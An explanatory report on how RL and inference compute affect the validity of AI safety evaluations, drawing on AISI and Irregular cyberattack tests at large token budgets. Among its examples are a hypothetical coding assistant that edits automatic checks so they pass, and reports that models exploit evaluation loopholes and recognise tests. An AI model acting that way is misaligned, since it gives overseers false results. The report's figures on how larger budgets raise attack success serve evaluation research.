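# Do AI Safety Evaluations Stay Valid When Progress Comes from Reinforcement Learning and Inference Compute?

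## What safety tests assume about how AI models improve

Safety evaluations are tests that developers, government institutes and independent groups run on AI models, usually before release, to judge how much harm a model could do and how it tends to behave. Many of their methods date from a time when developers improved models mostly by training bigger ones on more text. Since late 2024, a growing part of the improvement has come from a later stage of training called reinforcement learning and from longer computation when the model is used. People draw broad conclusions from limited tests, and some of those conclusions depend on how the model improved.

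### Three places to spend compute

Developers can improve a language model by using more computation (compute) at any of three points. The amount of compute used at each point is called a scaling axis.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from very large amounts of text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers track progress at this stage by measuring the model's loss on a test text. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in the text, then average the results, and a lower average is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of a model shown "I really like", where the next token is "chocolate".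 If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is 0.69, and at a probability of 0.9 it is 0.11.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises its outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can be based on human preferences between answers or, in RL with verifiable rewards, on an automatic check, such as the known answer to a maths problem or a set of tests for a computer program.

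Inference means running a trained model on a task. Inference compute, which many sources call test-time compute, is the computation this takes. Evaluators usually cap it with a token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt.

Until about 2023, most progress came from the first of these axes, pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes much of the progress from OpenAI's GPT-1 to its GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with RL to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard school mathematics contest. They showed that accuracy rose both with the compute OpenAI had put into RL and with the compute the model used on each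 problem. Models that work this way are called reasoning models, and within a year or so the leading developers all sold them.

Some of the best public evidence for the size of this shift arrived two years later, when developers published their loss figures. Loss depends only on pretraining, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, so a model that gets much better at the same loss must have got better some other way. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists these values for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

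| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rises 22 points while the loss barely changes. GPT-4.5, a much larger pretraining effort, has clearly the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show a milder version of the pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so that about 18 months of gains came from what it did after pretraining. The shared base model explains why the loss stayed flat from GPT-4o to o3.

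### The mix in 2026

How developers now divide their compute among the axes is only partly public. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis described spending on RL as generally small compared with spending on pretraining, but exceptions have appeared since. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining on Grok 4, and Cursor, which sells a coding tool, disclosed that RL on its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Composer is a specialised coding model, though, so it is weak evidence about the largest general models. Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) offers a looser indication that a complete frontier post-training programme is moving out of most groups' reach because of the resources it requires, much as pretraining did at the start of 2023.

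Anthropic has given a figure for total training compute without separating out RL. One of its founders, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply there that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to have used more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that final training runs take only a small share of research and development compute at the three companies it examined, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, so even a complete account of those runs would leave out a good deal.

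Pretraining is still improving models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 and argued that the other methods mostly draw on intelligence that pretraining supplies. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data, and by late 2026 the company had got below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Most of that fall is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

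The exact shape of that curve is uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that its test dataset is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this and reads the data as showing almost no change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 on. On that account, OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from RL, other late-stage training and reasoning, while its gains in 2026 came from pretraining as well. Evaluators therefore face progress on all of these axes at once, rather than a shift from one to another.

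### Inference in use and inference in training

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes two uses of inference compute, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) develops the distinction further. *Inference-at-deployment* is extra compute used to answer a user's request. *Inference-during-training* is extra compute that a developer uses to run a model on tasks in the laboratory, so that a model can be trained on the results. OpenAI's o1 was an early case of scaling at deployment. For training, Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have made o3 partly by running o1 many times and using the output as training data.

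Ord's clearest illustration of the training route is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017. Its neural network suggested promising moves for a given board position. Adding a search procedure, which called the network thousands of times to explore moves and countermoves, made the program play much better but much more slowly. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves chosen with search. The new network alone played nearly as well as the old one with search, and it played even better when search was added, so the cycle could be repeated. With language models, a developer can similarly generate many attempts at mathematics and programming problems, keep the ones that a checker accepts, and train on those.

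When a model improves through inference during training, the gains are in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, by the time an evaluator receives it. A test at an ordinary token budget should therefore detect much of the improvement. When the gains come from inference at deployment, the model's capability depends partly on how much the user pays. Ord notes that OpenAI was soon charging ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most inference compute. A person with one harmful project can also spend their whole budget on it, while a company serving millions of customers could not afford to spend that much on each of them.

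For a sense of scale, Ord's 2025 essay offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective increase = increase in pretraining + 0.7 × increase in inference

A hundredfold increase in inference compute, or two orders of magnitude, counts as 1.4 orders of magnitude of pretraining, which is a pretraining run about 25 times larger. None of it counts toward the training-compute thresholds that some laws use. Ord warns against relying too heavily on the formula. The benefit varies a lot from task to task, and many techniques stop helping after a few orders of magnitude. But developers keep raising that limit, and some newer models keep improving with far more compute per task than they ever used in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) calls this compute extrapolation.

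### From a test result to a judgement about safety

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that governments' plans for regulating advanced AI largely rested on the assumption that scaling up pretraining is how models become more capable. Safety evaluations rest on a similar assumption, but it is harder to see because it is built into details like the token limit or the choice of questions.

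Safety evaluations come in two broad types. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. A *behavioural evaluation* tests what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, for example whether it refuses harmful requests, deceives users or cheats on tasks.

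A model that passes a capability test can do the task, but a model that fails may be able to do it too, because the evaluator may have used a clumsy prompt, withheld a useful tool or stopped too early. Evaluators therefore work on *elicitation*, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. They rewrite prompts, supply software tools, allow repeated attempts and sometimes train the model further on the kind of task being tested. A low score supports a claim of safety only as far as the elicitation was good. Very high scores cause a different problem called *saturation*, in which the test no longer separates one model from another or rules out danger. Developers often want these tests to rule out danger, but the results do not always allow it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the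 models would give meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

Using either type of result to decide whether to release a model means assuming that the test budget matches what a user can afford, that the score reflects the real hazard, and that the model will behave in use as it did in the test. Capability tests depend most on the first two assumptions and behavioural tests on the third, but there is overlap. For instance, a refusal rate measured in brief chats may not hold for a model that works all night on one job.

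Testing a model with a small token budget can understate what it could do with a larger one. Suppose an evaluator gives a model one attempt at each of many network intrusions, with a fixed token budget, and it succeeds in 2% of them. The evaluator will probably describe the capability as weak. But if the 2% reflects luck within each attempt, so that every target is equally open to a retry, and an attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, then a hundred independent attempts at one target have about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may fail for the same reason every time, so the true figure could be far lower. Only a test with a larger budget would settle it. A modest budget was a tolerable stand-in for a large one when most of the improvement came from pretraining and extra tokens helped little, but it is a poor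 one for models trained to use more tokens.

A test score can misstate a model's hazard even when the compute budget is held fixed. Evaluators might have adopted a biology exam because, among the models available then, those with high marks also gave better practical advice about laboratory work. Pretraining on a broad range of text tends to improve both, but RL improves some skills much more than others. SemiAnalysis notes that when OpenAI applied RL to GPT-4o to make o1, the largest gains came in subjects where a program can check the answer. Such training rewards tasks that resemble an exam with an answer key far more than tasks like rescuing a failing cell culture. A new model might therefore score twenty points higher on the exam with hardly any more practical skill, and judging it by the old pass mark would overstate the danger. Or exam marks might reach their ceiling while RL on long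 research tasks keeps improving practical skill, and the test would miss that improvement.

Tests of conduct can miss behavior that appears only in longer tasks. Suppose a coding assistant behaves honestly when evaluators test it with short requests. Its developer then trains it with RL on long programming jobs, rewarding it whenever the automatic checks pass. After several hours of failed repairs for a user, the model edits the checks so that they pass. The earlier test result was accurate but of little help, because the test included neither the repeated failures nor the incentive to edit the checks. RL matters here because it shapes what a model does to get a high score, and tests are scored too. Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. They also report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation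 awareness.

These cases are invented, so they show only that each step can fail. Finding out whether a step does fail, and by how much, requires checking each test separately.

### The attribution problem

It is hard to isolate the effect of RL or inference compute on a safety result because developers change many things between releases: the base model, the RL, how long the model reasons, and the software that supplies tools and memory (the harness or scaffolding). If a new release scores higher on a hacking test or cheats more often, comparing it with the previous release cannot by itself show which changes were responsible.

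Epoch AI publishes an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The best score on it grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI writes that this acceleration "roughly coincides" with reasoning models and more RL. In another Epoch AI analysis, which separates models by type, the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Both findings are consistent with RL and inference speeding up progress. But the timing is weak evidence about the cause, because o1 appeared in September 2024, five months after the index's turning point, and METR's measure of the length of task that models can complete has its own turning point in October.

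The same release scores can support very different explanations of why AI progress sped up, and the scores alone can't show which is right. The blogger nostalgebraist gives an example in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024. The slope of OpenAI's scores roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many observers credit the first speedup to RL for reasoning and the second to AI agents that help with the developers' own research. But each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so nostalgebraist asks why the second speedup shouldn't be the same RL effect, reaching Anthropic a year later.

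Even the clean comparison between GPT-4o and o3 does not isolate the effect of RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gain to RL, which is reasonable given that the loss is nearly constant. But o3 also uses far more tokens per problem than GPT-4o and can use tools while reasoning. The nearly constant loss rules out better pretraining as the explanation, but it does not separate the effects of RL, extra tokens and tool use.

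Even with better record-keeping, there may be no single answer to how much of the progress is due to RL. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge, later training as letting it access that knowledge, and the harness as letting it apply the knowledge. If that is right, the size of each contribution depends on the others. Suppose a model scores 20 on some test, 25 with a better base model, 30 with more RL instead, and 50 with both. Someone who adds the RL first will credit it with 10 points of the 30-point gain, someone who adds it last will credit it with 25, and both will be correct. A more useful question is what happens to a given test when one axis changes and the rest stay the same.

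Researchers have three study designs for approaching that question, in rising order of control.

The loosest comparison is between model releases. It requires only access to the models, covers long stretches of time, and tests what the public receives. But anything can differ between releases, so a trend across them can show that a test result has changed but not why.

A tighter design varies the inference budget of a single model. The evaluator gives the model the same tasks with, for example, one million, ten million, and a hundred million tokens, then plots the score against the inference compute allowed to get a *capability curve*. Since the weights and tools stay the same, any difference in score beyond chance comes from the budget. If the curve is still climbing at the largest budget, the evaluator has found only a lower bound on what the model can do. This design cannot show how the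 model learned to use a large budget well, which is often through RL.

The most controlled design compares checkpoints (copies of the model that the developer saves partway through training) from one RL run. Early and late checkpoints share a base model and training recipe, so if the evaluator also gives them the same tools and token budget, they differ mainly in the amount of RL. RL often makes a model reason at greater length, so without a token cap the late checkpoints would use more inference compute too. The result still comes from one run with one set of rewards, and another developer's RL could change behaviour differently.

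OpenAI's two charts for o1 amounted to small versions of the last two designs, using a maths contest instead of a safety test. An outside evaluator with ordinary paid access can often vary a model's inference budget, but can study its training checkpoints only if the developer agrees.

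## Cyberattack tests with larger token budgets

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its cyberattack tests with much larger token budgets than usual.

Most of these are capture-the-flag tasks, a format from security competitions. The model works in a simulated computer system with a deliberate weakness and tries to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. A program checks the answer, so nobody has to judge partial success. AISI keeps the tasks private and sorts them into four levels of difficulty. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the lowest level suits someone like a data analyst who knows little about security, and the highest typically requires at least ten years of experience. Only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time are at the highest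 level.

### The March 2026 study

AISI's long-running comparisons allow 2.5 million tokens per attempt. For most of the period they cover, a larger budget would have changed little. In March 2026, AISI published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, a company that tests the offensive-security skills of AI models. The study explains that older models stopped improving early in a run because they lost track of their situation, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches. Irregular had described the same problems in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Models often wrote correct commands but could not maintain an understanding of the target or decide what to try next when one route was blocked.

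Models then got better at long tasks. On Irregular's hardest private tasks, the success rate was near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Each figure is an average across the best models at the time, using the tools Irregular had then. Irregular credits better reasoning, better training data and better tools, so the jump can't be attributed to reinforcement learning or token use alone.

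For the March study, AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of their private tasks, with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps the agent takes). No model can read 50 million tokens at once, so AISI added a compaction tool, which lets a model keep track of more of its history within the fixed amount of text it can read at one time. Irregular did something similar.

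Larger token budgets raised success rates for both older and newer models, and newer models gained more. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times as large as evaluators typically allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

That 8% would be about six tasks, since *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the suite as 71 tasks with five attempts at each. AISI says its samples are large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. The evidence that performance improves with more tokens is stronger. McFadyen and colleagues analysed results on the 71 tasks for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. They set a low bar for "still improving", a gain of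 at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

The result depends partly on the software around the model, since a model without compaction could not have used 50 million tokens at all. AISI says it cannot precisely separate the model's contribution from the software's. However, old and new models ran with the same type of tooling, and the new ones benefited more from it. At least part of that difference must therefore come from the models themselves, whether from RL on long tasks or a better base model.

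Models also received feedback on whether they had completed the task. Agents don't get this help in many jobs, though an attacker can often tell whether a break-in has worked. Cheating could also inflate scores, so AISI reviews transcripts by hand to rule it out, as it describes in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

Individual attempts were not very expensive. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averaged under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, while a few approached $100. At AISI's average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model. The total grows when an evaluator repeats the tests for every new model and every version of the tools, and it grows faster if the budget per attempt has to keep rising.

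### Extending the curve

How fast the budget would have to rise depends on how capability grows with the number of tokens used. AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. To show how this could affect a risk assessment, AISI gives a hypothetical example in which a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

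Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is a 25-fold increase, or 4.64 doublings, so

gain per doubling = (30 − 5) / log₂(50 / 2) = 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 percentage points

A budget of 500 million tokens is another 3.32 doublings. If the success rate kept rising by 5.4 percentage points per doubling, it would reach 30 + 3.32 × 5.4, or about 48%.

The line cannot stay straight forever, because it would fall below 0% under about 1 million tokens and rise above 100% past around 410 billion. The success rate has to flatten at both ends, and at the upper end it may do so long before 100%. Some tasks may be beyond the model at any budget, and more tokens won't rescue a long run in which the model made an unrecoverable mistake hours earlier. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents on four benchmarks kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but each doubling of the budget eventually produced a smaller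 gain.

The bend does not have to start at 50 million tokens, though. An S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle, and 30% is still on the way up. A standard S-curve (a logistic function of the logarithm of the budget) through the same two points gives about 66% at 500 million tokens. A curve that levels off just after 50 million gives little more than 30%. All three curves pass through AISI's two figures, so an evaluator cannot use those figures alone to predict what an attacker with a much larger budget could do. Testing intermediate budgets would help show whether the curve is getting steeper or flatter. AISI lists how to estimate high-budget performance from smaller runs as an open question.

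### Time horizons at two budgets

In July 2026 AISI returned to the subject in *More compute, more capability*, this time measuring models by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR tracks horizons for software work, and AISI calculates them for its cyber tasks at a success rate of 80%. To get the human times, AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

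The July results compare that budget with one 20 times larger. The doubling times in the table come from The Decoder's news report on the results, *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

| | At 2.5 million tokens | At 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| 80% horizon of one recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
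| Doubling time of the frontier horizon, past year | 67 to 91 days | 40 to 50 days |

At the frontier, using 20 times as many tokens made the time horizon 7 times as long. If the horizon grows as a power of the token budget, the exponent is log 7 / log 20, or about 0.65. Doubling the tokens then multiplies the horizon by about 1.6, and doubling the horizon takes about 2.9 times the tokens. These figures are rough because AISI gives the horizon at the smaller budget only as roughly 2 hours. If it were 1.5 hours, the horizon would have grown about ninefold, and if it were 2.5 hours, less than sixfold.

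The larger budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. Among models released over the past year, AISI's trend line for the frontier is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million on the same sort of tasks. The slope is on a logarithmic scale, so the difference compounds. For example, a horizon that doubles every 80 days grows about 24-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 50 days, a 60% faster rate, grows nearly 160-fold. A government that used the slower trend to decide how quickly to strengthen its defences would be preparing for a horizon several times shorter than the faster trend predicts.

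The trend lines separate because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did. A low cap hides some of this progress, and some of the progress it does show comes from newer models needing fewer tokens. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve more of the tasks, solve them more reliably and use fewer tokens when they succeed. If an older model needed 4 million tokens for a task and its successor needs 2 million, only the successor would succeed under a 2.5-million-token cap, even though the older model could solve the task with a larger budget. Neither trend is more correct than the other, because they measure what an attacker can do with different amounts of money.

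AISI kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens partly so that new models could be compared with old ones, and partly so that the test would still produce failures. Calculating a horizon requires failures because the horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%. In May, AISI reported that success rates without the cap are so high that horizons cannot be calculated. Even with the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

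The July figures are therefore less certain than they look. The longest task in the suite in May took experts 12 hours, so unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation that depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The 2-hour horizon looks surprisingly low. GPT-5.5 was among the models in the July comparison, and with the same 2.5 million tokens it had already been solving nearly all of the tasks longer than eight hours. Failures on shorter tasks could pull a fitted horizon down, but AISI does not explain the difference. There is good evidence that a larger budget lengthens the horizon, since the underlying success rates rise for every model. The factor of seven is much less certain, because it depends on six long tasks, few of which have a timed human baseline.

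### The Last Ones

A low token cap affects long tasks most. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. Tasks that take people longer tended to need more tokens, though individual tasks varied a lot. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. When an evaluator sets one limit for the whole suite, the long tasks run out of tokens first and are scored as failures, while the short ones get a full attempt.

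The clearest case is The Last Ones, a cyber range described in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (2026) by Folkerts and colleagues at AISI and Irregular. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack instead of solving one isolated puzzle. This one represents a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish the attack on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

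That is 1.5 million tokens for each hour of expert work. At that rate, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would end the attempt less than two expert hours into the attack, and the evaluator would record a failure even if the model could have continued. But the rate varies. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview used at most about 0.3 million tokens per expert hour, a fifth as many, on the tasks of more than eight hours that they solved within 2.5 million tokens. Evaluators can use human time to make a first guess at the token budget a task needs, but that guess can be wrong by a factor of five or more.

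Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, with a limit of 100 million tokens. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5, which finished in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, the difference between the two checkpoints could easily be due to chance. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. So Mythos Preview probably did improve between checkpoints, at an unchanged token limit. AISI does not say what further training Anthropic had done between the two, so these results can't show how much RL contributed.

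A larger token budget helps only if the model is capable enough to use it. McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on this range with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, and three were still making progress at the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early in the attack, apparently because it was not capable enough to go further. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview also levelled off, but at a high average number of steps. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A failure at 2.5 million tokens does not show that a model has reached its limit. An evaluator can conclude this with more confidence, at least with the tools the model had, when its progress has stayed flat over tens of millions of tokens.

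The range is easier to attack than a real target. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. A long attempt with many false starts uses more tokens but carries no risk of discovery. On a monitored network, every extra hour of activity gives defenders another chance to notice the attack, so some of the gain from a larger budget would probably disappear. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access. AISI is now building ranges with active defences.

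### Choosing a budget by its cost

An evaluator still has to stop somewhere, and stopping at a round number of tokens has little to do with what an attacker would do. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure that starts from the attacker's finances:

expected cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

A leading model solved one of Irregular's cryptography challenges in only 1.7% of attempts, but each attempt cost $3.81, so the expected cost of a success was $224. On a harder challenge in a simulated network, the model succeeded 4.16% of the time at $40.18 per attempt, or $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either amount, and Irregular argues that evaluators should treat tasks like these as practically solved.

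Cost per success can also help set the token budget. With very few tokens per attempt, almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows and more attempts succeed, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs that have little chance of succeeding. AISI and Irregular found this dip on their difficult challenges, and they suggest looking for it to estimate capability without overspending.

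The dip in tokens per success can occur at a much smaller budget than the one needed to show what a model can do. With a budget of 2 million tokens, AISI's illustrative model succeeds 5% of the time, so it uses about 40 million tokens per success. With 50 million, it succeeds 30% of the time. If the additional successes are spread evenly over the doublings in between, and each run stops when it succeeds, the average run uses about 39 million tokens, or about 130 million per success. The smaller budget therefore uses about a third as many tokens per success, although the larger one raises the success rate sixfold.

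The better budget for an attacker depends on how the 5% success rate is spread across tasks. If every task has a 5% chance on each short attempt, then 25 short attempts use the same 50 million tokens as one long attempt and succeed at least once about 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long one. If the model instead always solves the easiest 5% of tasks in a short run and never solves the others, repeating short runs doesn't help, and only a long run will solve harder tasks. The Last Ones is one of these harder tasks, since no 2-million-token attempt has finished it. An evaluator needs to know the tokens used per success for each task or group of similar tasks, because an average over a mixed suite will favour the budget that suits the easy tasks.

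Irregular says the measure suits only attackers who can try many targets, or retry the same one, and who lose little when an attempt fails. A state agency that wants to enter one well-guarded system unnoticed cares much more about the chance of success on the first few attempts. The measure also gives no number for a task that a model has never solved. In that case, Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, since failing after spending $10,000 on tokens is very different from failing after spending $2.

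Prices are another complication, because they differ greatly between models and keep changing. In July, AISI priced a 100-million-token run on its cyber ranges at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. The DeepSeek model was the cheapest but also performed worst, getting less far through The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5 had. But if a future model combined the skill of Opus 4.6 with DeepSeek's price, an attack that now costs hundreds of dollars in failed runs would cost a few dollars, even if success rates stayed the same. Irregular suggests publishing token counts alongside dollar figures so that readers can recalculate costs when prices fall.

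Independent results on public tests show how much the benefit of a larger budget varies, even within cybersecurity. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran a range of models on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, with spending limits in dollars. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per challenge and 86.4% with $2.10. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% at the higher limit, but most of its successes cost less than $0.80, so raising the limit helped it little. A strong model may not need a large budget on an easier public test.

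They also gave models the defensive task of investigating past attacks by searching a company's security records. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made several hundred more tool calls. The best models reached nearly their full score within about 20 calls per question. Success depended more on choosing the right searches than on the amount of reasoning. If that pattern holds more widely, larger budgets will help attackers more than defenders. But the evidence so far is one defensive test, and its questions are old and public enough that models could answer some from memory.

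Refusals can distort these scores far more than the token budget does. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it refused every attempt before taking any action, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 91% of the time and scored 9.4%. A larger budget would not reveal what these models can do as long as they keep refusing. The scores measure the models' safeguards rather than what someone who bypassed those safeguards could do.

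A small token budget can be enough to rank models, even if it makes every score too low. When AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones at 2.5 million tokens, the best open models performed like closed models released four or five months earlier. AISI repeated the comparison at 50 million tokens with a larger set of tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. The budget does matter when testing whether a model has reached a threshold for dangerous capability, because that depends on the level of its score.

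AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets. It is trying to define what it calls a minimum informative budget by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model complete harder tasks. To keep costs down, AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that continues an evaluation where the results are still uncertain and ends it where the estimates have settled.

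## Where extra inference compute helps and where it does not

Large token budgets are well suited to hacking because a model can run an exploit and get almost immediate feedback on whether it worked. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI ran a similar experiment on five public benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Raising the budget above its usual level added about 12 percentage points on two of the benchmarks and almost nothing on two others.

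### Six models on five benchmarks

The experiment used three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Newer models have since overtaken them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were at the top of Epoch AI's index in September 2026, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

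Three of the benchmarks give the model software tools. TerminalBench has command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro has tasks that require changing real software projects, and FrontierMath has problems that typically take a research mathematician several hours. The other two need only a written answer. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level questions from many fields, and HealthBench has medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors.

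McFadyen and colleagues made three changes to the usual test setup. They raised the limit to between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. When a model's context passed 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier part. Models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and after each one they received a standard message inviting them to refine the answer or try something quite different. A second model ended the attempt if it judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

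Each model made ten attempts at each of 398 tasks, for a total of nearly 24,000 attempts across all models. In five of the ten, the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

### Calculating a capability curve

The paper builds its capability curves from two numbers per attempt. One is the best score the attempt ever reached, sᵢ, which is 1 or 0 on a pass-or-fail task. The other is the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score, κᵢ. For N attempts, the curve at a budget of t tokens is

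S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if the attempt had reached its best score by then and 0 if it had not.

Suppose a model makes five attempts, each capped at 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 400,000, 2 million and 7 million tokens, and two fail. The curve stays at zero until 400,000 tokens, where it rises to 20%, then rises to 40% at 2 million and 60% at 7 million.

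To judge whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap, and express the difference as a gain per tenfold increase in tokens:

growth at the cap = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

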